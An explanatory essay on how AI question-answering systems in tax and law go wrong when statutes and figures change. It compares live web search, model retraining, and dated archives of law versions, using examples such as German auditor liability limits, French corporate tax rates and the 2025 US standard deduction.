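# Keeping an AI's ground truth valid when laws and facts change every year

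## How a correct answer becomes a wrong one

Ground truth is the set of answers or texts that an AI system, or a test of it, treats as correct. In tax, benefits, savings and regulation, legislators and agencies change the rules every year, so an answer that an expert approved last winter may now be wrong. People who build and study these systems disagree about where to keep the ground truth: in recent models with live web search, in a dated archive of legal texts, in tested computer code, or with a qualified person who is responsible for the advice.

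A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its facts come from the text its developer trained it on, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. A law that a parliament passes after the cutoff is missing until the developer retrains the model. Many developers therefore add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents in a reference corpus and gives them to the model along with the question, so that it can answer from the documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. The corpus may be the open web, a publisher's database or a few hundred pages that a benefits office has put together. To evaluate the system, engineers give it test questions and compare its replies with an answer key, the stored correct answers.

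Ground truth can go out of date in the model, the corpus or the answer key, and not necessarily in all three at once. An outdated answer key is perhaps the most awkward case, because the test marks a correct reply wrong and the developers then try to fix a system that was working.

### How laws change

Legislatures seldom rewrite a whole statute. They pass an amending act, much of which is a list of edits. In a typical case, Germany's 2021 financial market integrity act (FISG) replaces two sentences in section 323 of the Commercial Code and repeals section 319a (Bundestag, 2021). An editor then works the edits into the statute to produce a consolidated text. A version is the wording of a provision between two amendments, and its validity window is the period in which it is in force.

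The FISG also shows how many dates a single act can have. The Bundestag passed it on 20 May 2021 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, dealt with it on 28 May, according to the Audit Committee Institute's *Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz* (2021), a briefing for company boards. The official gazette published it on 10 June, as the accounting firm BDO notes, and most of it entered into force on 1 July. The duty of certain companies to set up an audit committee began only on 1 January 2022. A rule can also be in force before it first applies. The new rules on the levy that pays for the supervision of company accounts were in force from 1 July 2021 but first applied to the 2022 levy year, and one section on advance payments first applied in full in 2024. A reader who saw "in force" in July 2021 and applied the new rules to that year's levy would have got it wrong.

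Tax law adds a further complication, because its rules usually apply to a particular tax year or financial year. The standard rate of French corporate income tax, set in Article 219 of the tax code, was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The 33.33% rate dates from 1993, according to *Taux normal*, a table from the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute. A reference text that gave this rate could have stayed correct for a quarter of a century without revision, and would then have needed four corrections in four years.

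Each rate in that series applies to financial years that open on or after 1 January of the year in question, according to BOFiP, the French tax administration's official commentary. A company whose financial year ran from July 2018 to June 2019 therefore paid the 2018 rate on profits it made in the spring of 2019. In both 2018 and 2019 the first €500,000 of profit was taxed at 28%, and the standard rate applied only above that. The timetable also changed. *Taux de l'IS*, by the law firm CMS, recounts that the finance act for 2017 set a calendar of reductions and the finance act for 2018 changed it. It was written after 2019 had begun, when a further change for that year was still on its way. That change came in a law of 24 July 2019, which altered the path for large companies, and the finance act for 2020 altered it again, as BOFiP records. A reader could find the right paragraph of article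 219 and still take the wrong rate because, according to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that paragraph would contain several rates from successive laws for financial years opening between 2019 and 2021.

Frequent revision is normal across the French tax code, not just for well-known provisions like Article 219. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected every article version they could obtain from the official database. For the main tax code, they collected 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles, an average of 5.69 versions per article. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94. The collection includes versions that take effect as late as 2031, because recent finance acts have delayed some provisions until then.

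These counts are only a rough guide to how often an answer changes. Some new versions make no substantive change. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a model draft test questions from amendments to German statutes, and one of the main reasons their legal reviewers rejected drafts was that the amendment was purely editorial. Figures can also change while the text of the law stays the same. Article 199 undecies A of the French code contains a ceiling per square metre that the administration revalues every year by a statutory index and publishes in its own guidance. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) adjusts more than 60 tax provisions for inflation every year. A system that watches only for amendments will miss all of these changes.

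### Two dates for every question

The as-of date is the date whose law governs the question. People often don't state it, so it has to be inferred from the facts. One of the test cases of Prior and colleagues asks whether a German police officer acted lawfully on 3 March 2017 when he stopped a motorist who smelled of alcohol and ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was on duty. Today an officer may order the sample alone in certain traffic cases, including drunk driving, but that exception took effect on 24 August 2017, so in March the officer still needed a judge. The date of the traffic stop is the only clue that the earlier law applies.

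The correct answer can also depend on when it is given, because a legislature can change the law for a period that has already begun. In October 2024 the IRS announced that the standard deduction, the amount a taxpayer may subtract from income without listing expenses, would be $15,000 for a single person in tax year 2025. On 4 July 2025, halfway through that tax year, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Public Law 119-21, which made $15,000 the wrong answer by raising the 2025 figure to $15,750. The IRS (2025) confirmed the new figure when it published the amounts for 2026. The figure for 2024, which Axios' *IRS releases 2025 tax brackets, inflation adjustments* (2024) gives as $14,600, did not change.

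| Date of the answer | Tax year 2024 | Tax year 2025 | Tax year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | $14,600 | $15,000 | not yet announced |
| 1 November 2025 | $14,600 | $15,750 | $16,100 |

The as-of date changes along each row, and the date of the answer changes down each column. Someone filing a 2025 return in early 2026 needs $15,750, but could end up with at least two official numbers that are wrong for that return, the superseded $15,000 and the following year's $16,100.

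The same act created deductions that had not existed when the year began. Workers in occupations that customarily receive tips may deduct up to $25,000 of them a year from 2025 through 2028, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a fact sheet of 14 July. Tips from January 2025 could qualify, although the act did not become law until six months later. The IRS had until 2 October to publish the list of eligible occupations, so for part of the summer the deduction was law but the official list was not yet out. The deputy Treasury secretary, Michael Faulkender, acknowledged in Fox Business' *'Big, beautiful bill' includes tax breaks for tips and overtime* that employers and taxpayers had not been accounting for the changes before the bill became law.

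A legislature can also turn a correct answer into an error by cancelling a rule's expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) explains that many of the act's tax provisions modify or extend those of the 2017 tax act. The 2017 act, for example, lifted the overall limitation on itemized deductions only for tax years 2018 to 2025. A guide from the spring of 2025 that gave 2025 as the last year was correct until July, when Congress made the removal permanent and added a new restriction for people in the top bracket.

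Keeping both dates also makes it possible to judge an old answer fairly. An adviser or chatbot that gave $15,000 in March 2025 was correct, but a record with only the tax year and the figure would make that answer look wrong.

### The auditor's case

In another case from Prior and colleagues, an auditor, P, examines the accounts of G-GmbH, a large unlisted company. P negligently overlooks serious irregularities and on 10 March 2020 signs an opinion stating without reservation that the accounts comply with the law. The company later loses €1.2 million as a result. Can it recover the full amount from P?

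A lawyer would start with section 323(1) of the Commercial Code, which gives the company a claim against an auditor who breaches the duties of the job. P breached the duty under section 317 to conduct the audit so as to uncover such irregularities, and the duty under section 322 to qualify or refuse the opinion. P was negligent, and the loss resulted from these breaches. But section 323(2) limits how much a negligent auditor owes for one audit, and in March 2020 the limit for a company of this kind was €1 million. G-GmbH therefore recovers €1 million and bears the remaining €200,000.

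The FISG raised that limit to €1.5 million. A system that uses section 323 from the current consolidated text follows the same steps, finds that €1.2 million is below €1.5 million, and advises the company that it can recover everything. The claim, the breach, the causation and the section number are all correct. If the company's finance director checks section 323, the official text will show €1.5 million and seem to confirm the advice.

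The same act also reworded sections 317 and 322. In the sentences relevant to this case, it replaced the German word for "undertaking" with the word for "corporation", which makes no difference to G-GmbH. So three of the sections involved have newer versions, but only one of the changes affects the result. If the loss had been €900,000, even the change to section 323 would have made no difference, because both limits are higher than that. A system can use the wrong version for a long time and still be right whenever the amendment doesn't affect the answer. This is one reason why a good record on everyday questions is weak evidence that a system handles dates properly.

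### Five errors of time

The auditor's case is an example of what Cymbler and colleagues call current-law substitution, in which the system applies the law now in force instead of the applicable version, the one that governs the facts on the as-of date. Answering "25%" to a question about French corporate tax in 2018 is the same error. Prior and colleagues use the term recency bias for a narrower situation, in which the model has the older provision available but still uses the newer one.

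A system can also err in the opposite direction, by using a rule that the legislature has replaced since the model's knowledge cutoff. Prior and colleagues call this post-cutoff staleness, and illustrate it with a tenant who receives notice from a landlord in February 2025 and objects by email. Until the end of 2024, the German Civil Code required such an objection to be in writing and signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. A model that learned the older rule will wrongly treat the objection as invalid. Instructing a system always to prefer the newest text would fix this error but not the one in the G-GmbH case, where the answer is wrong because it came from the newest text.

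A third error is to apply a future rule too early. Legislators often publish rules years before they take effect. The French finance act of 30 December 2017, for example, already contained the 25% corporate tax rate for 2022, so anyone searching for the rate in early 2018 could find 25% in an enacted law. Without its effective date, that figure would have looked like the current rate.

Lawyers also refer to versions indirectly. A court deciding a dispute about old facts will cite an article "in its version prior to" a named law, and the system must work out which version that was. For the French corporate rate, "before the law of 24 July 2019" means the calendar in the finance act for 2018. The current text is wrong, and so is the calendar in the finance act for 2017, even though it also predates the 2019 law. Cymbler and colleagues describe systems that resolve such a phrase to the current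 text or to an arbitrary older version.

Lastly, a system can confuse versions in a before-and-after comparison. To answer "How did the FISG change the limit on an auditor's liability?", the model needs the text of the same paragraph from before and after the change. If the search program returns only the higher-scoring version, the model may fill in the other from memory or attach the right figures to the wrong periods.

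Retrieval is prone to these errors because versions of the same law are so alike. Every version of article 219 has the number 219, and neighbouring versions may differ by a single figure. Typical search programs rank documents by how close their meaning is to that of the question, and on that measure the versions are nearly indistinguishable. The evidence is stronger for some errors than for others. Cymbler and colleagues observed current-law substitution consistently across leading models, and the German test covers both that error and staleness. The scored questions in the French study did not test for the other three errors, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how retrieval works.

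All five differ from invention, which is what most people mean by AI "hallucination", such as citing a statute that no parliament passed or a ruling that no court gave. The two are easy to confuse. Thomson Reuters' *Why general AI tools fail at professional tax research*, a marketing page for its own AI tax product, lists as typical hallucinations a threshold from a prior tax year, a ruling that later guidance has superseded and a sunset date that has already passed. These are realistic mistakes, but none is an invention. A useful test is whether the rule in the answer was, or will be, the law on some other date. There is such a date for the €1.5 million in the auditor's case, but not for an imaginary section 323z.

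The two kinds of error need different checks. Looking up the citation exposes an imaginary section, but it doesn't catch what Cymbler and colleagues call a "real but inapplicable version". Only comparing the as-of date with the version's validity window will catch that. Incorrect comparisons are a partial exception to the test. A reply that the FISG lowered the auditor's limit from €1.5 million to €1 million was never true on any date, but both figures are genuine, and the way to find the mistake is still to check which figure belongs to which period.

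## The view that newer models and live search are enough

A firm that wants an AI to answer tax questions could rent a general-purpose model, turn on web search and switch to a newer model whenever one comes out, without doing anything else to keep up with changes in the law.

The main appeal of relying on newer models and live search is that it saves work. Someone has to build and update a dated archive separately for each country and area of law, whereas one chatbot can take a question about French corporate tax and then one about a German tenancy. The firm doesn't need to run the search engine either. According to *Web Search*, Amazon's documentation for an AWS tool, customers don't have to host a search index or manage the crawlers that collect web pages.

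Changes also usually appear first on official websites. Parliaments and tax agencies publish new rules there and everyone else copies them, so a commercial database or a benefits office's own corpus will normally be a little behind. The web contains figures that aren't in any statute, such as the French ceiling per square metre that the tax administration revalues every year.

Model developers recommend search for this kind of question. After ChatGPT gave a savings journalist an outdated limit on deposit protection, OpenAI told him that its models' answers don't cover events after their training data ends "unless tools are used", and recommended selecting the built-in search tool, as Jenkin (2026) reports in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* After Which?, the British consumer organisation that Jenkin writes for, tested five chatbots, OpenAI said the search tool's links were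 particularly useful in consumer finance, "where up-to-date information matters", and that its own tests with search enabled had produced different results.

Neither OpenAI nor Google claimed in its statement that search is enough. OpenAI added that ChatGPT isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser, and Google told Which? that its products recommend consulting a professional on legal and financial matters. People who rely only on a chatbot with search are assuming that search is enough.

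### From question to citation

Someone filling in a 2025 US tax return in early 2026 might ask a chatbot for a single person's standard deduction. The correct answer is $15,750, because a July 2025 change in the law raised the deduction from $15,000.

The process starts with what the model learned in training. If its training data ends before July 2025, the model can only have learned $15,000 as the figure for that year. Even if the data runs later, the older figure has an advantage because websites had almost nine months to repeat it.

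The model then either answers from memory or calls the search tool. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers, explains that Claude models search when a request depends on changing information, such as current rates, and answer directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. A question about a tax allowance could be mistaken for either kind. *Look It Up* (2025) included a set of questions that all needed current information. Models searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of them and answered the rest from memory.

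Whether a model searches can depend on how the question is worded. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions outside their stored knowledge. Two small, fast models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, searched on 98–99% of the questions that contained a hint of time, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77–82% of those that didn't. The researchers identified these hints afterwards with a crude word search, so the exact gap may be unreliable. Still, people who ask about an allowance or a limit often give no such hint. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It answered from older, less protective US standards, with no sign of doubt, although the level was the limit that the EU had set in February 2024.

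A programmer can remove this risk by making search compulsory, an option described in OpenAI's guide *Web search*. But compulsory search has a drawback when no answer exists yet, as with the 2026 standard deduction in March 2025. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. The models declined these questions much more reliably when the retrieved pages included evidence that there was no answer.

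Next the model writes a query. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that search agents, models that search repeatedly as they work on a question, rarely put a date in their queries on legal questions. Anthropic lets programmers set the websites and the user's location but not an as-of date, so any date has to come from the query. Adding the tax year wouldn't help much with the standard deduction, because "standard deduction 2025" closely matches the IRS announcement of October 2024, which gives $15,000, the figure from before the change of July 2025. A better query would mention that change, but a model that hasn't learned about it has no reason to do so.

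The search engine then returns a ranked list. Anthropic's tool gives each result an address, a title, the content and a "page age", which records when the site was last updated, not when a rule took effect. Correcting a typing error can therefore make a page with last year's figure look up to date. Ranking by date can also do harm when the older law applies. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues attached invented publication dates to passages and had language models rank them. The models ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, although the text was the same. In the auditor's case, that preference would favour the wrong limit.

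The model may read only part of what the search finds. OpenAI's tool lets reasoning models open a page and look for words within it, and programmers can choose how much of the search results reaches the model. They can also restrict the tool to stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before it reads them. This removes irrelevant text but could also keep the line with an amount and drop the line with its tax year. Fan and colleagues observed that web results often cut statutory provisions short and mix them with commentary.

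Finally, the tool attaches citations. Anthropic's include the page's title, its address and up to 150 characters of its text. That is enough to check that the page contains the figure, but probably not to see whether a later act changed it. In the example, the link could lead to a genuine IRS announcement that gives $15,000. OpenAI also offers programmers a full list of the addresses the model consulted, which is usually longer than the list of citations. An engineer could use it to check whether the model retrieved a page with $15,750 but didn't use it.

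Defenders of this view can reply that a careful firm would limit searches to official sites, and OpenAI's tool accepts up to 100 permitted domains. That would exclude old blog posts and forum threads, but not the IRS's announcement of October 2024.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Search matters most for what a model hasn't learned, and developers usually describe where its knowledge ends with a single cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues set out to measure this boundary without access to the training data. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have known before the event. That is about seven questions for each week of the period. One is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death.

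Each model had to answer briefly or write that it didn't know. A language model acting as judge compared each reply with the answer key and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). The researchers then ordered the scores by date and used a program to look for sudden shifts. The program divides the sequence into periods within which the scores are as similar as possible, and penalizes each extra division to avoid finding too many breaks. The researchers also tracked refusals, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events it has some information on.

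| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks found by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's scores roughly fit a single cutoff date, averaging about 1.7 points until late 2024 and then falling steeply. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. A user who relied on its stated cutoff would expect it to know 2024 law as well as 2022 law, but on this evidence it probably didn't. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is more worrying for anyone running a model without search. After its break, its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but it refused only 32% of questions,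 compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the model for its own cutoff doesn't help, because all three gave a date that was too early.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early breaks reflect stages of training, in which a large body of text ending in one year is followed by smaller additions from later years. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that recent web crawls contain a lot of old material, so a model's effective cutoff can fall well before the date of its newest data. The first explanation calls for some caution. Models from nine different companies show a break in February 2023, which could come from shared data or something in the questions rather than from nine similar training histories. The questions are also about news, and a change to a tax threshold gets far less coverage than the death of an actor, so knowledge of the law may decline earlier.

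Models also recall older law less well. Fan and colleagues asked models to recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law from 13 amended versions dated 2000 to 2025. Every model did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to its training cutoff, and worse on both newer and older ones. If the same holds for later models, each release will be best at recalling a more recent period but no better than before at recalling earlier law.

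### Training new law into a model

Developers can also update an existing model by continuing its training on recent text. Researchers who tried this with law soon found that training on new text can overwrite what the model learned from older material.

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) trained models to classify legislation and human rights cases, using training data from one period at a time, oldest first. This improved results on later documents in three of six datasets, but in the others the models fitted the most recent period too closely. Methods that limit forgetting, such as mixing saved older examples into the new training data, reduced the problem. The paper tested only on later documents, citing limited practical need for good performance on past ones. That makes sense for sorting incoming documents, but a lawyer in the auditor's case needs the law of 2020.

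A year later, Santosh and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, tried to keep the old knowledge intact. They froze GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained small add-on modules on European court judgments in date order. Whenever the model's errors on incoming judgments rose well above their recent level, the system added a new module and stopped changing the previous one. For each new text, it blends the modules, giving most weight to those trained on similar material. But it measures similarity by content and has no field for an as-of date, so two questions about section 323 of the German Commercial Code, one set in 2020 and one in 2022, would get almost the same blend. *TiMoE* (2025) addresses this by training separate modules on two-year slices of text and switching off those whose data runs past the date of the question.

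*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for simply continuing to train models. The researchers trained six small open models further on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs, then tested them on questions from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and five also improved on earlier events. General abilities hardly changed. Most of the gains came in the first third of the training, so short, regular updates look feasible.

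But the models also lost many correct answers, which the averages don't show. OLMo2-7B, the model that improved most, corrected its answers to 26.0% of the older true-or-false questions but got 9.3% wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Across all their experiments, Öncel and colleagues estimate that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. Someone who maintains a tax chatbot would have to retest everything after each update, including answers about rules that hadn't changed.

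Law might fare worse than news in such training. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older events to overlap between crawls, as only 30–40% of the addresses in the new web data had not appeared in an earlier one. An old news article usually stays where it is, but when an official site updates a consolidated text at the same address, the next crawl picks up only the new wording. The researchers didn't test statutes, so this is only a plausible concern.

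Engineers can instead edit single facts in a model, but later edits can overwrite earlier ones here too, according to *MEMOIR* (2025). The paper proposes a way to reduce this overwriting and tests it on sequences of 1,000 edits, whereas the main French tax code alone has had about 20,000 article versions.

Fan and colleagues trained an agent to change how it searches rather than to update its facts. They used 3,584 legal questions, 2,104 of which named a year, and rewarded correct final answers. The training gave extra weight to uncertain planning decisions, such as whether to put a date in the query, and the agent learned to include one consistently. This may be the most promising way to improve live search, but their system also relied on a local collection of statutes with validity windows, so it is only partly an example of this view.

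All methods that store law in the model lag behind changes in the law. Prior and colleagues point out that ChronosLex and LexTempus can adapt only after a new rule has appeared in the training data. Frequent retraining shortens the delay, but the system still needs search for the days just after a change.

### What the view predicts

If live search is enough, a model that uses it should do about as well on rules that changed after its training cutoff as on rules that have been stable for years. It should also start giving the new answer within days of a change on the official page. Most remaining errors should come from questions where the model either skipped the search or read an unreliable site, so requiring it to search official sites should remove them. Evidence that models open the right page and still apply the wrong version of a rule would count heavily against this view.

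If the view is right, newer models should also make fewer mistakes about past law, since it offers no other remedy for those mistakes. Even if they don't, a weaker version of the view could still hold, that search is enough for questions about today's law. That version would suit someone asking about this year's savings allowance, but it would not be enough for G-GmbH.

The most direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions twice, once with access to the open web and once with an archive that returns only the version in force on the as-of date. If newer models and live search are enough, the archive should improve the answers too little to justify the cost of maintaining it.

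## The view that answers should come from a dated archive of the law

An archive that returns only the version in force on a given date must contain every version of every provision, each with the dates it was in force. People who favour such an archive want the system to work out which date a question concerns and then exclude every version not in force on that date, however well the text matches the question. Prior and colleagues call this treating temporal validity as a "hard constraint". Cymbler and colleagues say that bigger or newer models won't remove the need for it, because even a model that had memorised every version of French tax law would have to work out which one a question calls for.

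Some of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, argues that tax professionals need answers that are current, traceable to a primary source and based on material that experts maintain. It sells CoCounsel Tax, an AI product that draws on its Checkpoint database. Its case is narrower than the researchers' because it covers only the current state of the law. Two of the French study's three researchers work at Talia, a Paris company, and the third works at the data company Databricks. The study's search program is proprietary. Prior and colleagues, who independently reached much the same conclusion, work at the Technical University of Munich and had funding from German public bodies.

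### Why ordinary search picks the wrong version

Most retrieval systems rely on embeddings. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. This works well for finding the right article among thousands, but it chooses poorly between two versions of the same article.

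Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, give an extreme example of near-duplicate versions from the UK. They compared the November 2012 and May 2022 versions of one part of a schedule to the Localism Act 2011. Each file was about 105 kilobytes. Only four of 351 lines had changed, and the enacted text differed in a single subparagraph, which a later act had removed. Most pairs in their collection differed more than this, partly because the researchers kept at most four versions of each part, often years apart. An archive with every version would contain many more near-duplicates.

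Putting a year in the question helps only a little, because the year has a weak effect on the question's embedding and the provision may not mention the years when it was in force.

Search can even favour the wrong version. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked about a setting called "bias" in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. That version had no such setting, and the search ranked its page last of seven, while pages for later versions that described the setting came first. The same could easily happen with law. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, asks whether Brazil's constitution contained a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because an amendment added that right in 2000. The version in force in 1999 doesn't contain the word "housing", so a search for that word will probably rank the later versions higher.

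A system could instead treat the date as one factor in the ranking. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) weights similarity to the question at 35%, the date at 25%, trustworthiness at 25% and links to other passages at 15%. A passage whose validity window has closed still gets 0.05 out of 1 for its date, so it loses less than a quarter of a point overall and can still rank first. In Xu's test, this method cut outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. That is a clear improvement, but 13.3% would be a high error rate for tax advice.

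Xu's date score also halves with every 30 days of a passage's age, even if the passage is still valid. Under the published formula, a valid rule more than about 130 days old gets a lower date score than an expired one. That would be a serious flaw in a legal archive, where a rate can stay correct for 25 years.

### What the archive contains

The French archive has one record for each version of each article. The table shows the main fields, with the version of article 219 that applied at the start of 2018 as an example.

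| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Connects all versions of an article | The same for every version of article 219 |
| Version identifier | Distinguishes this version from the others | LEGIARTI000036431672 |
| Start date | Opens the validity window | 1 January 2018 |
| End date | Closes the window | Set when another version takes over |
| Status | In force, modified, repealed or not yet in force | Modified |
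| Text | Goes to the model | Sets the standard rate at 33⅓% |

Cymbler and colleagues built the archive from Légifrance, the official French legal database, which lets programs request articles directly. One type of request returns an article's current version and another returns its whole history, so a developer who used only the first would get official text but no past law. The researchers listed the articles in the main tax code, its four annexes and the book of tax procedures, and requested the history of each one. This gave them 32,436 versions of 8,076 articles, or about four per article. They can run the program again without creating duplicates, which makes it fairly easy to add new versions.

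Even official dates need checking. Twenty records had placeholder dates in the years 2222 or 2999, which the researchers kept the system from using. Some versions were "stillborn", meaning that another amendment replaced them before they took effect. The archive's earliest start date, in 1938, is for an article in the book of tax procedures, which dates only from 1981–82. The date comes from an older decree whose rule the article took over. A program that relied on that date would cite the book for years before it existed.

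### From a date to a version

With these records, a system can answer a question in four steps:

1. Extract the as-of date from the question.
2. Find the articles or sections that bear on the question.
3. For each one, select the version whose validity window contains the as-of date.
4. Give the selected text to the model, along with the question.

Prior and colleagues carry out the third step before the second. In the auditor's case, their system would first find the date, 10 March 2020, using a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). The language model would then identify the Commercial Code as the relevant statute. Next, the system would discard every version that was not in force on that day, leaving at most one version of each section. This would remove the text with the €1.5 million limit before the search began, so it couldn't outrank the older one. The search should then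 find section 323 and give the model the version that limits a negligent auditor's liability to €1 million.

The date filter only ensures that the model uses the right text, and the model still has to do the legal reasoning. For example, the 2020 version set a higher limit for audits of listed companies, so the model has to determine that G-GmbH is not listed.

The fourth step can also go wrong if the article is long. Cymbler and colleagues at first gave the model no more than 6,000 characters of each article, and in a handful of cases this cut off the figure that answered the question. They raised the limit to 8,000 and now give the model the beginning of the article and the passages most relevant to the question. Giving it whole articles made the answers worse, apparently because the extra text distracted it.

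### Ways of finding the provision

Prior and colleagues tested two search methods with the same date filter. In one, an embedding search finds the six closest passages and the model receives the full sections they come from. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks the sections itself. The two methods performed similarly, although the table of contents did slightly better on questions that involved several sections. When the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the filter matters more than the search method.

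The French system finds the article first and then the version. It combines an embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives more weight to rarer words. Its index holds the first, middle and last versions of each article, so a question can match wording from different periods. The system takes the five best matches and looks up the version of each article that was in force on the as-of date, whether or not that version was in the index. When it found the right article, it rarely chose the wrong version.

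Finding the article may be harder in practice than in this test, where 175 of the 209 scored questions contained the article number. Cymbler and colleagues point out that a lawyer's question often would too, but someone asking a benefits office about a housing allowance seldom knows the number.

Fan and colleagues use a language model to extract the date, which could in principle handle phrasings that a fixed pattern would miss. Their archive covers 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. After filtering by date, the system runs an exact keyword search, an embedding search and a BM25 search, and combines the three rankings:

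score = 3 / (60 + keyword rank) + 2 / (60 + embedding rank) + 1 / (60 + BM25 rank)

Ranking first in the exact keyword search therefore counts as much as ranking first in both other searches combined. This makes sense for law, because a matching article number is much stronger evidence than a general resemblance. The system also keeps web search, but directs it to court interpretations and commentary that the archive doesn't contain.

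### Graphs of versions and changes

The designs so far work well for the question "What was the limit in March 2020?" but less well for "When did the limit change?" The answer to the second question depends on two texts and may not appear in either. VersionRAG, a system by Stuhlmann and colleagues, therefore stores the changes themselves. It arranges documents and their versions in a graph, a network of linked records. To build the graph, a program compares each version with the next, and a language model writes a short description of each difference. The system searches these descriptions for questions about a change. For questions about the content of one version, it uses an embedding search restricted to that version.

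The stored changes clearly helped with questions about changes, but the graph otherwise added little. Without the change records, it answered 86.1% of all questions correctly, against 85.5% for a plain filter on version labels. The researchers made this comparison with only one model and on software manuals, but it suggests that a firm whose clients ask only what the law was on a certain date could use a table and a filter instead.

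VersionRAG also can't convert a date into a version, which a legal archive needs to do. It can answer a question about "the 2012-11-22 version" of an act, but not one about events in March 2015 unless someone first works out which version was in force then. Stuhlmann and colleagues leave this to future work.

*Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (De Martim, 2025) proposes a more detailed graph. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, uses article 6 of the constitution, which lists social rights, as an example. The graph has one record for the article itself, which persists through amendments, one for each dated version of its text, and one for each "action", a command in an amending law that ends one version and starts the next. The action in Constitutional Amendment 26 ended the 1988 version of article 6 and started the version that includes housing. If a judgment cites the article "in its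 version prior to Amendment 26", a program can follow the link from the action to the version it ended. This would resolve indirect references to older versions, which a date filter alone doesn't address.

The example also shows how precise the dates have to be. The new version's label is dated 14 February 2000, when the amendment was signed, but the amendment took effect on publication the next day. A system that used the label instead of the validity window would apply the new version a day early. One day rarely matters in constitutional law, but in tax law the same mistake could apply the wrong rate to a sale.

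Much of this graph doesn't have to be inferred from the text. As *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) notes, statutes are already divided into articles and paragraphs, and amendments create and end versions. Still, de Martim presents a design with worked examples but no scored test, and Cymbler and colleagues got their results without a graph. The extra work of building one is best justified for questions about what changed, which law changed it and which version a court meant.

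### Questions that a date filter can't settle alone

People often leave the date out of their questions. The French and German studies both used test questions that included dates, so neither shows what happens without one. A system could assume that the question is about today, which is usually right, but it would then apply current law to old events. It could also ask the user for the date. With an archive, it can ask only when the date matters, because it can check whether the provision has changed in recent years. If all the versions since 2015 give the same answer, the system doesn't need to ask.

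Other questions contain too many dates. If G-GmbH's loss had occurred in August 2021, after the liability limit went up, the question would contain two dates, and a regular expression couldn't tell that the one that counts is March 2020, when the duty was breached. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, describe a similar problem in China, where a court in 2023 might have to decide a dispute over a 2016 guarantee after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021.

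Letting the model choose the decisive event reintroduces some of the risk that the filter was meant to remove. The models that Huang and colleagues tested gave correct answers to abstract questions about which law applies, but tended to apply the newer law to actual cases. Restating the rules helped considerably, but many errors remained. It might be safer to retrieve the version of the law for each date and label it with the period when it was in force, though the model would still have to choose between the two versions.

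Transitional rules are a more serious difficulty, because the version in force on the right date may not be the one that applies. A filter that uses only the start and end of a validity window would return Germany's new levy rules for a question about the levy in September 2021, when they were in force but did not yet apply. Huang and colleagues note that newer provisions may also govern earlier events in some cases, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties' rights better.

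Defenders of the archive can answer that it should store more dates. De Martim recommends separate fields for when a rule enters into force, when it applies and when the official system recorded it. With the recording date, an archive could show that someone who said in March 2025 that the US standard deduction for that year was $15,000 was right at the time. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules, already distinguishes the times when a rule is in force, has effect and applies. But the French records have only one start date and one end date, so a system that uses them must also find the transitional clause, which may be in a different law.

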